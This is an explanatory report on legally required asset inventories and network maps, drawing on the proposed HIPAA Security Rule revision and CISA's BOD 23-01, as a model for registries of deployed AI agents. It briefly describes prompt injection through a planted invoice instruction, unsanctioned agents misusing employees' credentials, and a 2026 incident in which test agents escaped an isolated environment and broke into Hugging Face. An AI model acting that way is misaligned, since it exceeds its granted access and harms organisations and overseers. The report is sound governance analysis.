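# Mandatory Asset Inventories as a Model for Registries of Deployed AI Systems

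## What is an asset inventory, and why might AI systems need one?

An asset inventory is a list of the hardware, software and data that an organisation uses, with identifying details for each item. Security teams keep these lists because they cannot protect, repair or switch off equipment they do not know about. In the United States, inventories are starting to become a legal requirement. In 2022 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 23-01, which ordered federal civilian agencies to keep better track of what is on their networks. *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a rule proposed by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) under the US health-privacy law HIPAA, would require health organisations to keep a written inventory. Lawyers and AI researchers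 have proposed similar records for AI systems, some of which can now open an organisation's files, send its mail and spend its money.

### Lists, maps and registries

CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), which nine agencies from six countries wrote for operators of power stations, waterworks and other industrial plants, describes how to compile an inventory. The operator first decides what counts as an asset and who will collect the data. Staff then inspect the site, survey the network and record the attributes of each item. The agencies give fourteen attributes high priority, including the manufacturer, model, operating system, network address, physical location, user accounts and how critical the item is. If a manufacturer announces a flaw in one version of a pump controller, an engineer with a current inventory can look up the affected sites that afternoon instead of phoning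 around to find them.

To show how the items in its inventory relate, an organisation draws a network map, which records how data moves between them and to and from the outside. If a clinic's inventory listed an appointment system and a billing program, the map might show that patient names pass from the first to the second every night, and then to a billing company in another state. The map can also include things the inventory leaves out. Under HHS's proposal, a clinic would leave a backup company's servers out of its inventory because it does not control them, but would have to put the company on its map. Much AI use is similar, in that the model runs on a supplier's machines and only the traffic to and from it crosses the organisation's own network.

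A registry is a maintained record that people other than its keeper can rely on, as house buyers rely on a land register. Here, an AI registry means a registry of deployed AI systems, kept for accountability, so that someone with a legitimate question about a system can find out what it is and who is responsible for it.

Organisations can fill any of these records by declaration or discovery. Declaration means asking people to report what they use, usually through a form or a yearly survey. Discovery means searching networks, devices, accounts and logs for what is there. CISA's guidance on *BOD 23-01* describes the most common ways to search a network, which are to have a scanner try to contact every address in a range or to have a monitor watch the traffic for signs of a new device. The search is worth repeating even for equipment the organisation already knows about, because an inactive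 device can drop out of the management software and need to be found again.

Each method roughly covers the other's gaps. A department head can explain what an AI tool is for and who looks after it, but will leave out tools she has forgotten, never knew about or does not want to disclose. A search of the logs will find a laptop that sends requests to an AI company all day, but may well not show whether its user is tidying up emails or ranking job applicants. NIST, the US standards agency, suggested in its draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* of December 2025 that organisations sort network traffic into four groups, including traffic from their own AI tools. It conceded that it is hard to tell whether traffic from outside comes from a human or a bot.

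An inventory's coverage is the share of existing items that it lists. If a hospital runs 200 AI deployments and its inventory lists 150 of them, coverage is 75 per cent. In practice, nobody knows the true total. If staff declare 150 deployments and a later search finds 30 more, the declared list covered at most 150 of 180, or about 83 per cent. The true figure could be lower, because both methods may have missed some deployments.

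### One deployment, taken apart

An AI system is harder to list than a printer because what looks like one thing to its user is made of parts that often belong to different companies. For example, a wholesaler's accounts office might use an AI assistant to deal with suppliers' invoices.

The central component is a model, the trained system that reads the invoice and works out a response. An AI company runs the model in a data centre, and the wholesaler neither built it nor holds a copy. The wholesaler's software sends requests to the model through a model API, an interface that the AI company provides. The model is part of an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as reading files or sending messages. According to the trade publication TechInformed, guidance that six security agencies issued in May 2026 lists external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows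 among an agent's working parts, and adds that some agents create sub-agents to carry out pieces of a task.

The invoice agent has connections to a mailbox, the accounting database and the bank's payment service. A connection is a link that lets an AI system reach a data source, tool, model API or other agent, together with its permissions, such as read-only access or authority to pay up to £5,000. To use a connection, the agent presents a credential, which may be a secret key or an ordinary user account. A named person, perhaps the head of accounts, should be the accountable owner, who answers for the whole arrangement.

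A deployment is an AI system put to a particular use by a particular organisation. One model can have thousands of deployments, but some well-known registry proposals cover only models. *AI Model Registries* (2024), for example, argues for a government record of AI models, with contact details for their developers. Such a record could have a single entry for the wholesaler's model and none for the wholesaler.

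NIST's draft gives nearly the same breakdown. It recommends that inventories include AI models, APIs, keys, agents and data, with "their integrations and permissions", and it calls elsewhere for a human to take responsibility for an AI system's actions. But the inventory recommendation appears only under the heading of AI for cyber defence. For securing AI systems themselves, NIST considers standard inventory practice sufficient, though it warns that embedded AI can be hard to spot.

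### Why the connections matter

The systems a model is connected to largely determine how much harm a mistake can do. A model with read-only access to a calendar can misreport a meeting or disclose an appointment to the wrong person, while the same version of that model with permission to make payments can send money to a stranger. A fraudster can also try to trigger such a payment by planting an instruction in an invoice, because language models sometimes fail to distinguish their user's instructions from other text, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out. An inventory that recorded only the model's name would have identical entries for the calendar and payment deployments.

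Permissions also spread in ways nobody planned. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts in AI governance at companies that are expanding their use of agents. Agents at these companies usually run under the account of whoever built them. One interviewee, from health care, explained that when a colleague with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it, anyone who can use the agent can also get at the records. Others worried about chains in which a company's agent deals with a supplier's agent that has access to a fourth or fifth party.

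Nearly all the practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed first wanted a list of agents showing who owns each one, where it is and whether it is still active. They also wanted "dependency graphs" of the tools and other agents each agent can reach. In cybersecurity terms, these are an inventory and a network map. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and their ten interviews are better evidence of what practitioners fear than of how often it happens. But security agencies share the concern. When CISA (2026) announced the May guidance, it traced several new risks to the autonomy and interconnectedness of agents. These include accountability gaps and privilege escalation, in which a system or an intruder gains more access than anyone meant to grant.

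### Systems that nobody approved

An unsanctioned deployment, which many writers call shadow AI, is an AI system that people use for an organisation's work without the organisation's approval. It takes a few common forms, which differ in how much evidence they leave.

The simplest form of unrecorded AI use is through a personal account. An employee pastes a contract into a chatbot under her own login, perhaps on her own phone, and the company has no invoice, no user record and possibly no network traffic to find. AI can also enter through software that the organisation approved years ago, when the supplier adds an AI feature and an update switches it on. In that case, nobody inside the organisation has broken a rule or made a decision. NIST's draft acknowledges that AI embedded in existing systems makes it harder to keep an inventory current, and that third-party products are especially difficult.

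Staff also build their own agents with "low-code" tools, which require little or no programming. Elsayed and Jones report that some companies have acquired thousands of agents in this way. These agents are only partly approved, since companies often encourage the experiments and management has approved the building tool, but no one has approved the particular agent. Ward (2026), in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, warns that unchecked agents can exploit employees' access to alter critical systems. Such an agent may be able to do this without a stolen password, because the employee who built it has given it a valid one.

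### Two things called a registry

Software engineers also use "registry" to mean a technical directory in which agents, or the programs that run them, look up other agents and tools. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five of these. In the MCP Registry, publishers post descriptions of tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools, so that other people's software can find and install the servers. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent's operator publishes a file called an "Agent Card" at a predictable web address. The file describes the agent's skills and how to log in to it.

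Operators list agents in these directories because they want others to find them, and an operator with something to hide can stay out. An entry describes what the agent offers, but it need not record what a particular organisation uses the agent for or who there is responsible for it. The literature on these directories also uses "discovery" to mean looking up an agent that somebody has advertised, whereas in an asset inventory it means finding one that nobody reported. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is closer to an accountability record because it is a directory inside a company, with access policies and lifecycle controls, and the company could presumably build such a record on top of it. From here on, "AI registry" means the accountability record.

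### The proposal

The proposal examined here would legally require organisations to record every AI system they deploy, every model API they call and every integration that gives an agent access to data, tools or other agents.

Most published schemes start from the individual agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested unique identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a tiered scheme by Werbach, modelled on corporate law. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, responsible deployer, data permissions and degree of autonomy, and give the deployer legal protections in return. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds a designated human owner for every AI identity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the most compulsory scheme. Agents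 that take economically significant actions would have to be registered, and the businesses they deal with would have to check the registration, much as banks check their customers. These schemes help identify an agent once someone encounters it. An inventory duty would instead require each organisation to list every AI system it runs, including those that never deal with outsiders.

Supporters mainly expect registries to speed up incident response. When a credential leaks or a supplier's model misbehaves, staff with a current registry could see which deployments to switch off and whom to call. Supporters also hope that each system will have a known owner and that fewer systems will stay hidden. Jen Easterly, CISA's director when the agency issued BOD 23-01, made the general argument for networks. AFCEA quotes her as calling knowledge of what is on a network "the first step for any organization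 to reduce risk".

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine responded by advising companies' lawyers to inventory all agentic tools, credentials and network access. Such an inventory would help a company work out what a runaway agent could reach. But no registry would have listed the agents' route into Hugging Face, because they got in by exploiting vulnerabilities rather than using access that someone had granted.

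Critics fear that inventories will create paperwork, go stale and help attackers. The cost of the paperwork is hard to estimate. National Law Review cites HHS's estimate of about $9.3 billion in first-year costs for the HIPAA proposal, but that figure covers many measures besides the inventory. Staleness is arguably a worse problem for AI than for servers, since an agent can make the list out of date by creating sub-agents without any human action. Attackers would also have reason to steal a record of which agents hold which permissions. Singh and colleagues want even the technical directories to avoid leaking capabilities, access patterns and organisational relationships. The industrial guidance seems to address the same risk, since its follow-up on keeping an accurate view of a plant's systems includes advice on securing that information, according to *CISA Offers Guidance for Securing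 OT Systems*.

Neither the European Union nor the US Congress has enacted the proposed duty in full. The EU's AI Act requires registration for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, and *Law at the Speed of AI* estimates that agents outside that annex are "probably the majority". In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. It would create what his office describes as a registry for trusted AI agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Companies that provide agents to consumers, for shopping and similar tasks, would have to register, but a bank or hospital would not have to register the agents it runs for its own work. Under the *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the commission could let providers register by self-attestation, with an evaluation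 to follow within 180 days. The bill was still in committee that July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The news site Forkast reports that as of 2026 no country has a single comprehensive statute on AI agents. A broader or narrower law, in China or South Korea for instance, could still include a recording duty, so the answer is more certain for the EU and the US than for the world as a whole.

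## What would the proposed HIPAA rule make health organisations record?

The HIPAA Security Rule governs how US health organisations protect electronic protected health information (ePHI), the patient data they hold in digital form. It applies to "covered entities" (health insurers, claims clearinghouses and most providers of care) and to their business associates, the companies that handle ePHI on their behalf. The rule dates from 2003 and was last revised in 2013, and it has never expressly required an inventory. The revision HHS proposed in January 2025 would make an inventory the first of the rule's administrative safeguards, at 45 CFR 164.308(a)(1). HHS estimates that about 822,600 covered establishments and a million business associates would have to comply.

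### The inventory, the map and their upkeep

Each organisation would have to keep "an accurate and thorough written inventory" of its technology assets and a network map. HHS defines a technology asset as any component of an electronic information system, including hardware, software, storage media and data. A hospital would therefore need entries for its scanners, appointment software and patient database.

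An entry would have four parts: the asset's identification, its version, the person accountable for it and its location. CISA's industrial guidance, by contrast, gives high priority to fourteen attributes. The version number would help staff meet the proposal's patching deadlines, which would be 15 calendar days for a critical weakness and 30 days for a high-risk one. An entry need not record what the asset is permitted to do. Elsewhere in the proposal, HHS would require technical controls on the access that people and technology assets have to systems holding ePHI. A hospital would therefore have to limit what a program can access, but its inventory might not show those limits.

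The network map would have to trace how ePHI enters, moves through and leaves the organisation's systems, and how anyone outside accesses it.

Organisations would have to review and update both documents at least once every 12 months, and whenever a change in their environment or operations might affect ePHI. The changes HHS lists include new assets, upgrades and patches, newly recognised threats, mergers, security incidents and changes in the law. A large hospital patches something most weeks, so the proposal, read literally, would require almost continuous updates. But it sets no deadline for recording a change.

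The inventory standard also does not prescribe a way of finding assets, whereas BOD 23-01 orders federal agencies to scan their networks every week. A hospital could compile its inventory entirely from declarations, provided the result was accurate and thorough. According to HHS's fact sheet on the proposal, *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, organisations would also have to scan for vulnerabilities at least every six months. These scans can find machines that nobody declared, so they might expose some of the gaps in an inventory.

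### Why the list includes equipment that holds no patient data

The inventory would also have to include assets that do not handle ePHI but could affect its security. One of HHS's examples is an internet-connected device that maintenance staff use to control a building's heating. If the device still has its factory password and shares a network with clinical systems, an intruder can use it to reach patient records. A card-payment system in a hospital gift shop could pose the same risk.

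Whether such a system counts would depend on how well the organisation has separated it, physically and electronically, from the systems that hold ePHI. But HHS would also count a system that stores user names and passwords for patient records, or the keys that decrypt those records, even if it is not connected to them.

This part of the proposal could cover AI systems that a narrower rule would miss. For example, a hospital's IT department might run an agent that resets staff passwords. The agent reads no patient records, but anyone who hijacked it could get into a doctor's account. The agent would therefore belong in the inventory under HHS's reasoning about stored passwords.

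### Why HHS left inventories out in 2003

HHS decided when it wrote the original rule that an inventory requirement would be redundant. The rule already required organisations to assess the threats to their ePHI in a risk analysis, and HHS assumed they would understand that they first had to know what they owned. After nearly twenty years of enforcement, HHS concluded that organisations "routinely disregard" this step. Its investigators often found organisations that did not know where all their ePHI was.

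The best numbers HHS offers come from its 2016 and 2017 audits of 166 covered entities and 41 business associates. Only 14 per cent of the covered entities and 17 per cent of the business associates were substantially meeting their duty to analyse risks. Results were even worse for the next step, reducing those risks to a reasonable level, where 94 per cent of covered entities and 88 per cent of business associates fell short. HHS argues that later cases show the same pattern. In one, an organisation failed to notice an intruder for 20 months, until ransomware encrypted its files, and investigators found signs that it may never have done a proper risk analysis.

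These audits are nearly a decade old, and they graded risk analysis as a whole, so they do not show how many organisations had an inventory. They are also awkward for HHS, because most of the audited organisations neglected risk analysis even though it was expressly required. Writing the inventory into the rule would not by itself make organisations do the work, but it would remove the excuse that nobody asked for one and give investigators a specific document to demand.

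The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises HHS, had already recommended that organisations identify where they store all patient information and inventory their applications and systems. The committee also wanted them to account for AI in their risk analyses.

### How customers and suppliers would divide the work

Health organisations rent much of their technology, so the proposal has to specify who records a system that one company owns and another uses. It bases this on control, because an organisation's inventory would cover the components of its electronic information system, which consists of resources "under the same direct management control".

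HHS applies the test to several cases. A clinic and the vendor of its cloud-based health records both control the records system and the ePHI in it, so both would include them in their inventories and on their maps. The clinic doesn't control its backup company's servers, so it would put the company on its map but not in its inventory. If a hospital uses an overseas contractor to process claims, the contractor would inventory its own machines and the hospital would inventory the machines it uses to send the claims. Each would only map the other's machines.

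If everyone complied, each asset would appear in at least one inventory and each transfer between companies would appear on two maps. After a breach, an investigator could compare the maps to look for a transfer that one side had failed to record. However, the standard does not provide for routine comparison, and each organisation would keep its own documents because there would be no central register.

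### What HHS expects of AI tools

The inventory standard does not mention AI. HHS discusses AI in section IV.K of the notice, a request for information on new technologies that also covers quantum computing and virtual reality. HHS's general position is that the Security Rule is technology-neutral, so existing duties apply to AI without special provisions.

HHS would expect an organisation's inventory to list any AI software that creates, receives, maintains or transmits ePHI, or interacts with it in some other way, including software that uses ePHI only as training data. Elsewhere in the notice, HHS includes tools that use AI to support clinical decisions in a list of software that belongs in an inventory.

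The organisation would then have to include each tool in its risk analysis. HHS wants that analysis to consider the type and amount of ePHI the tool can access, who the data is disclosed to, and who receives the output. HHS says it is paying attention to training because generative AI tools have sometimes reproduced names and personal details from their training data. It also endorses its advisory committee's view that organisations should repeat the analysis throughout an AI system's life.

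All of these questions concern where data goes. They suit the tools HHS describes, which summarise records, help to read scans or write up consultations. They suit agents less well, because an agent with permission to cancel appointments or reorder drugs can do harm without disclosing any data. The notice quotes a statutory definition of AI that covers "an intelligent software agent", and the rule's general duties extend to the integrity and availability of ePHI as well as its confidentiality, so an agent that could corrupt or delete records would fall within the rule. But HHS offers no guidance on how to record what such an agent can do.

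Section IV.K also has less legal force than the standard. It is part of the explanation that precedes the proposed text, so HHS could revise or drop it in a final rule without changing the standard. HHS seems to have considered the matter unsettled, since it asked the public whether any technology might endanger ePHI in ways the rule could not address unless it were amended.

### A note-taking tool, party by party

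AI note-taking tools, which HHS calls ambient scribes, are a good test of the proposal because several companies handle the same conversation. Suppose a doctor lets a vendor's app on a hospital tablet listen to a consultation. The app sends the speech to the vendor's online service, which forwards it through a model API to another company. That company's model returns a draft note, and the doctor corrects it and saves it in the hospital's records system.

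The vendor is a business associate of the hospital. If the model company handles ePHI for the vendor, it is the vendor's subcontractor, and HHS treats subcontractors as business associates too. Each of the three would have to keep its own inventory and map, roughly as follows.

| | In its inventory | On its network map |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The tablets, the app, the records system and the saved notes; possibly the vendor's online service | The path of the speech from tablet to vendor and of the draft back again; possibly the model company |
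| Vendor | The online service and any speech or drafts it stores | The hospital's app as the source of the speech, and the model company as the place it goes next |
| Model company | The model, the machines it controls and any requests it keeps | The vendor's service, from which speech arrives and to which drafts return |

Two items in the hospital's row are doubtful. Whether the hospital must list the vendor's online service depends on whether it has "direct management control" over the service. The hospital may be able to create user accounts, choose templates and delete recordings, in which case the service resembles the cloud-based records system that HHS would have both parties list. But the hospital cannot alter or inspect the underlying software, and in that respect the service resembles the backup company's servers. Section IV.K supports listing the service, because the hospital is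 using AI software to create ePHI. HHS considered deleting "direct management control" to make the rule clearer for cloud computing, but decided to keep it and asked commenters how much control customers have over cloud applications.

It is also unclear how far the hospital's map must extend. The proposed text requires a map of how ePHI enters, moves through and leaves the hospital's own systems, and the speech has already left those systems when it reaches the model company. On that reading, the map could stop at the vendor. HHS's explanation suggests a broader reading, since it would have a customer map a supplier's assets because they affect the security of ePHI, and the model company's machines also affect it. HHS's examples for this standard involve only a customer and a direct supplier, so they do not settle the question. If the model company suffered a breach, a hospital whose map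 stopped at the vendor would not know from its own records that its patients' conversations were involved.

Keeping the entries current would also be difficult. If the vendor replaced the model with a newer one or switched to a different model company, it would have to update its own documents. The hospital might not find out, because its app would look the same and carry the same version number. According to HHS's fact sheet, business associates' new duties to their customers would include verifying technical safeguards every year and giving notice within 24 hours of activating a contingency plan. The fact sheet does not list a duty to report a change of model, so a hospital that wanted such notice would probably have to write it into the contract.

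### What it would cost

HHS does not separately estimate the cost of the inventory or the map. It calls the inventory a "baseline expectation" of the risk analysis that organisations must already do, and lists the work among costs that are hard to quantify because the extra effort would vary so much. This is a defensible way to measure a new rule's effect, since an organisation that already complies would have little more to do. But HHS's case for the rule is that many organisations do not comply, and they would have to pay for the work.

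On HHS's figures, a security analyst's time costs $119.94 an hour, so one extra hour at every covered establishment and business associate would cost about $219 million. If the inventory and map together took an average of ten hours, a purely illustrative figure, they would add about $2.2 billion.

HHS estimates that the rest of the rule would cost $9.3 billion in the first year. Covered entities and business associates would pay about $4.66 billion, and their largest expenses would be writing new policies and dividing networks into separate segments. About 742,000 employers that sponsor health plans and receive ePHI from them would pay another $4.66 billion. HHS expects costs of about $6 billion in each of the following four years.

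HHS calculates that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7 to 16 per cent. That calculation counts only the costs of covered entities and business associates, which come to about $2.3 billion a year when spread over five years. Employers' costs add roughly $4.6 billion a year. Including them would triple both the total cost and the necessary reduction, which would rise to between about a fifth and a half. HHS also did the calculation using the number of large breaches instead of people affected, again without employers' costs, and found that breaches would have to fall by 30 to 59 per cent. None of these figures isolates the benefit of an inventory.

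### The industry's objections

The proposal drew more than 4,700 public comments. The EHR Association, a trade body for companies that develop electronic health records, reported in *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) that most of the industry agreed the rule needed updating. It said commenters broadly supported measures such as encryption but objected to the proposal's cost, breadth and speed.

Many commenters ridiculed the estimate that a yearly compliance audit would take two hours. The EHR Association calculated that a single developer of health records software would need more than 12,700 hours to comply with the rule. By HHS's figures, the average regulated organisation would need about 21 hours. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because HHS's average includes tiny medical practices and the association, which lobbies for software companies, was describing one of them. Even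 so, HHS's average is hard to believe for a large hospital, which would have to divide its networks, test its defences and rewrite its contracts in that time.

The objection most relevant to the inventory concerns scope. Commenters accepted that secondary systems can endanger ePHI, but feared that HHS's definition would bring a whole enterprise under the rule because one line of its business handled patient data. The EHR Association proposed covering only systems that handle ePHI directly or "materially affect its security". This threshold would shorten the inventory, but someone would have to decide which systems are material before anyone had listed them. A busy IT department might dismiss a device like the heating controller in HHS's example as immaterial.

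Commenters also wanted requirements that varied with an organisation's size and risk, because some small practices have no security staff. Almost all of them opposed the deadline, which would fall 180 days after the rule took effect. The EHR Association asked for at least 18 months to comply with the most demanding parts.

Agencies normally answer comments when they issue a final rule, which HHS has not yet done, but it addressed several of the objections in advance in its 2025 notice. HHS argued that organisations should need no extra time because most of the duties already existed in some form, although it proposed a longer transition for rewriting contracts with business associates. It considered exempting small and rural providers from one of the costlier requirements, yearly tests in which specialists try to break into the network. It decided against this because about 90 per cent of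 providers are small, and an exemption would leave a gap that criminals could exploit. On cost, it cited industry data that put the average cost of a health care breach in 2023 at $10.93 million.

OCR, the HHS office that enforces the rule, has added little since. According to the EHR Association, OCR director Paula Stannard has commented publicly only once, at an industry conference in 2026, where she acknowledged the concerns about cost and stressed how much cyberattacks cost the industry.

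### Where the proposal stands

HHS had planned to issue a final rule in May 2026 but did not, and the next regulatory agenda moved the proposal to the list of long-term actions, with a target of July 2027. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026), took the new date as a sign that HHS would probably still finalise the rule in some form. The EHR Association was less sure that the result would resemble the original, given the Trump administration's preference for deregulation. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (November 2026), it still considered both a final rule and a new proposal possible, and it favoured a new proposal.

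HHS did issue a final HIPAA rule that month, but it amends the separate Privacy Rule, which covers patients' access to their information and record sharing between providers. The amendment took nearly six years from proposal to completion, according to *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026). A long delay is therefore weak evidence that HHS has abandoned the security proposal, and HHS may well miss its July 2027 target too.

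If HHS met the target and kept its original timetable, the rule would take effect 60 days after publication and organisations would have another 180 days to comply, so the first compulsory inventories would be due in about March 2028. Until a new rule takes effect, the 2013 version of the Security Rule remains in force. It already requires a hospital that uses an AI note-taking tool to include the tool in a risk analysis, and HHS believes the hospital cannot do that properly without an inventory.

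## How does BOD 23-01 make federal agencies look for their assets?

BOD 23-01, which CISA issued on 3 October 2022, requires federal agencies to search their networks automatically and on a set timetable, whereas HHS's proposal would let a hospital choose how to find its equipment. Agencies had until 3 April 2023 to start the searches. Federal law obliges civilian agencies to comply with such directives, but exempts national security systems and some Defense Department and intelligence agency systems.

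### What prompted the directive

When CISA announced the directive, it said the SolarWinds intrusions had shown how little it could see of the risks on federal networks. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network-management program, and several federal agencies installed the updates. When the attack was discovered that December, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the affected copies, which they could do only if they knew where Orion was running. A complete inventory would have shortened the search for affected machines, though it would not have kept the intruders out, because Orion was approved software from a trusted supplier.

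President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that CISA presented the directive as a way to advance the order's goals, particularly better detection of vulnerabilities.

### The search timetable

The directive divides the work into two tasks. Asset discovery identifies which network addresses devices are using. Vulnerability enumeration then examines each device, lists details such as its operating system and applications, and checks for outdated software, missing updates and unsafe settings.

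Agencies must run asset discovery every 7 days, covering at least all the IPv4 space they use. IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and an agency that holds 65,536 of them can try every one. A single standard subnet in the newer system, IPv6, has 2^64 addresses, and a scanner trying a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to get through them. The directive still covers devices with IPv6 addresses, but agencies have to find them in other ways.

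Every 14 days, agencies must start enumerating vulnerabilities on every asset they have discovered, including laptops that staff have taken home. On computers the agency manages, the scanner should log in with privileged credentials, or a program installed on the machine should do the check, because a scanner that cannot log in detects little of the installed software. Agencies must also update the scanner's list of known flaws within 24 hours of each vendor update.

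The directive uses the word "initiate" for these scans because, according to CISA's (2022) implementation guidance, scanning a large network may take more than 14 days. In that case, the agency starts the next scan anyway. It must begin sending results to a dashboard within 72 hours of finishing a scan, or of starting the next one if the last is incomplete.

Together, these allowances mean that a flaw in a new server could take 31 days to reach the dashboard. Suppose a technician connects the server just after a scan has begun. The next scan starts 14 days later and, on a slow network, is still running 14 days after that. The agency then has three more days to send whatever results it has. If the scan has not yet reached the server, the delay could be longer.

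In an emergency, agencies must be able to start a search for particular assets or flaws within 72 hours of a request from CISA and hand over the available results within 7 days of the request. If attackers began exploiting one brand of firewall, for example, CISA could ask every civilian agency where it had that brand without waiting for the regular cycle.

### Four ways to find a device

CISA lets agencies choose their tools and names four methods: active scanning, passive monitoring of traffic, log queries and API queries.

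An active scanner tries every address in a range, so it can find a forgotten printer that has been idle for months. It will miss a laptop that is switched off or a device behind a firewall that blocks the scanner's messages.

A passive monitor detects any device whose traffic passes its point on the network, even one that doesn't respond to a scanner. But it can't detect a forgotten printer until somebody prints something, and it misses traffic that takes another route.

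Logs are records that computers keep of events such as logins. One useful log lists every device that the network has given an address, so an analyst can search it for devices missing from the inventory. This works even for devices that are no longer on the network, if the agency kept the log.

API queries suit cloud computing, where customers create servers by sending a request to the provider's software. The provider needs a record of every server to run it and bill for it, so an agency can request a list from the provider's system. The list should be nearly complete for the account queried, but it will not include servers in an account that an employee opened with a credit card and never reported.

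An agency that wants high coverage needs several of these methods. runZero, which sells discovery software, likewise notes that each kind of scan finds only certain assets.

### What CISA sees

The results go to dashboards run under Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a CISA programme that supplies agencies with monitoring tools. Each agency has its own dashboard, which feeds a federal one. BOD 23-01 required a dashboard update that would let CISA's analysts see vulnerability data for individual machines. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also told agencies to submit asset information automatically in its guidance for the 2023 fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov.

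Agencies must also report on the scanning itself in a common data schema, a standard format that CISA published to make agencies' records comparable. The data include the times of scans, whether the scanner managed to log in to each machine, and when the scanner last received an updated list of flaws. CISA uses these data to measure the cadence, rigour and completeness of scanning, or roughly how often an agency scans, how thoroughly it examines each machine and how many of its machines it reaches.

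If an office reports no vulnerabilities, its computers may have none, or the scanner may have failed to log in to any of them. CISA can use the scanning records to tell the difference without relying on the agency's word. The records are less useful for checking whether an agency has missed any machines, because it can count only those it has found.

CISA reports progress to OMB every quarter and sends a yearly status report to OMB, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director. The next section covers how well agencies have complied.

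The resulting list is also narrower than the inventory HHS proposes. CISA states that the directive covers only basic discovery and vulnerability enumeration, not the management of hardware, software or configurations. An agency could comply without mapping its network or recording what a machine is for and who is accountable for it.

### What is in scope

The directive covers unclassified information systems that a civilian agency uses, or that another organisation runs on its behalf. On those systems, it applies to every reportable asset that has an IPv4 or IPv6 address and can be reached over an IPv4 or IPv6 network. These assets include servers, workstations, virtual machines, routers, firewalls and network printers, whether they are in the agency's building, on the move or in a cloud where the agency controls the machines. Internet phones and cameras also count, because attackers have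 targeted them as hard to protect.

Employees' own devices are in scope if the agency allows them on its internal network, but not if they only connect through a website. Physically separate guest wireless networks are out of scope, as are systems with no connection to the agency's other systems.

The directive's two most important exclusions for AI are "ephemeral" assets, such as containers, and software as a service (SaaS) that a third party manages. Containers are packages of software that a computer can start in seconds and discard when a job is done. SaaS programs run on a supplier's machines, and customers typically use them through a browser.

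Both exclusions make sense for a directive about finding and fixing flaws. An agency usually cannot scan or patch a supplier's servers, and there is little point in patching a container that will be gone within hours when staff can correct the template it came from. The exclusions make less sense for holding someone accountable for what an AI system does. An agent that runs for ten minutes can still send a payment or delete a database, and its short life makes it harder to investigate afterwards.

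The table applies the directive's scope to five common ways of using AI.

| Arrangement | What the required searches should find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use a chatbot on a supplier's website | The agency's own computers | The chatbot and what staff type into it |
| A program on an agency server calls a model API | The server, and probably the program | The model, its supplier and the data sent to it |
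| An agent runs in a container for ten minutes | The computer hosting the container, if the agency controls it | The agent |
| An agent runs all year on an agency's virtual machine | The virtual machine, and probably the agent's software | The agent's purpose, owner and permissions |
| The agency runs a model on its own server | The server | Which model it is and who uses it |

The searches would work best on AI that resembles a traditional server, but even then they would find the machine more reliably than the deployment, because one server could host 40 deployments behind a single address.

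In December 2024, CISA narrowed the SaaS gap with BOD 25-01, which requires agencies to identify specific cloud tenants, check their settings and bring them into line with CISA's security baselines (CISA, 2024). A tenant is a customer's own area within a cloud service, such as an agency's accounts and files in an online office suite. If the suite included an AI assistant, the agency's record of the tenant would not by itself show whether anyone had switched the assistant on or which files it could open.

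### How often an agency needs to search

Even without these exclusions, weekly searches would miss most short-lived agents. In a simple model, the chance of finding an asset depends on its lifetime and the time between searches.

Suppose an agency searches every T days and an asset appears at a random moment between two searches. The wait until the next search is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to T days. Suppose also that lifetimes are exponential with a mean of L days, which implies that an old asset is no more likely to disappear tomorrow than a new one. The chance that the asset survives a wait of u days is e^(−u/L). Averaging this over every wait from 0 to T gives the chance that a search catches the asset while it exists:

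P = (L/T)(1 − e^(−T/L))

| Mean lifetime | Daily search | Weekly search | Yearly search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 1 day | 63% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 98% | 89% | 8% |
| 730 days | 99.9% | 99.5% | 79% |

Weekly searches work very well for servers that last two years, and a yearly search would still catch about four in five of them. The interval matters much more for a trial deployment that lasts a month, which a weekly search would probably find and a yearly search would probably miss. The yearly column also shows roughly what would happen under HHS's proposal if a hospital did only the 12-monthly review and didn't update its inventory when something changed.

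If the number of assets stays steady, the same formula gives the list's average coverage between searches. With 30-day lifetimes and weekly searches, coverage is 100 per cent just after a search and falls to 79 per cent just before the next, for an average of 89 per cent.

The exponential assumption matters little for short-lived assets. If every asset lasted exactly one day, a weekly search would catch one in seven, which is also 14 per cent. The model's assumption that a search finds everything present at that moment matters more. Real scanners miss some assets, so the percentages are upper limits for a search that takes a single snapshot.

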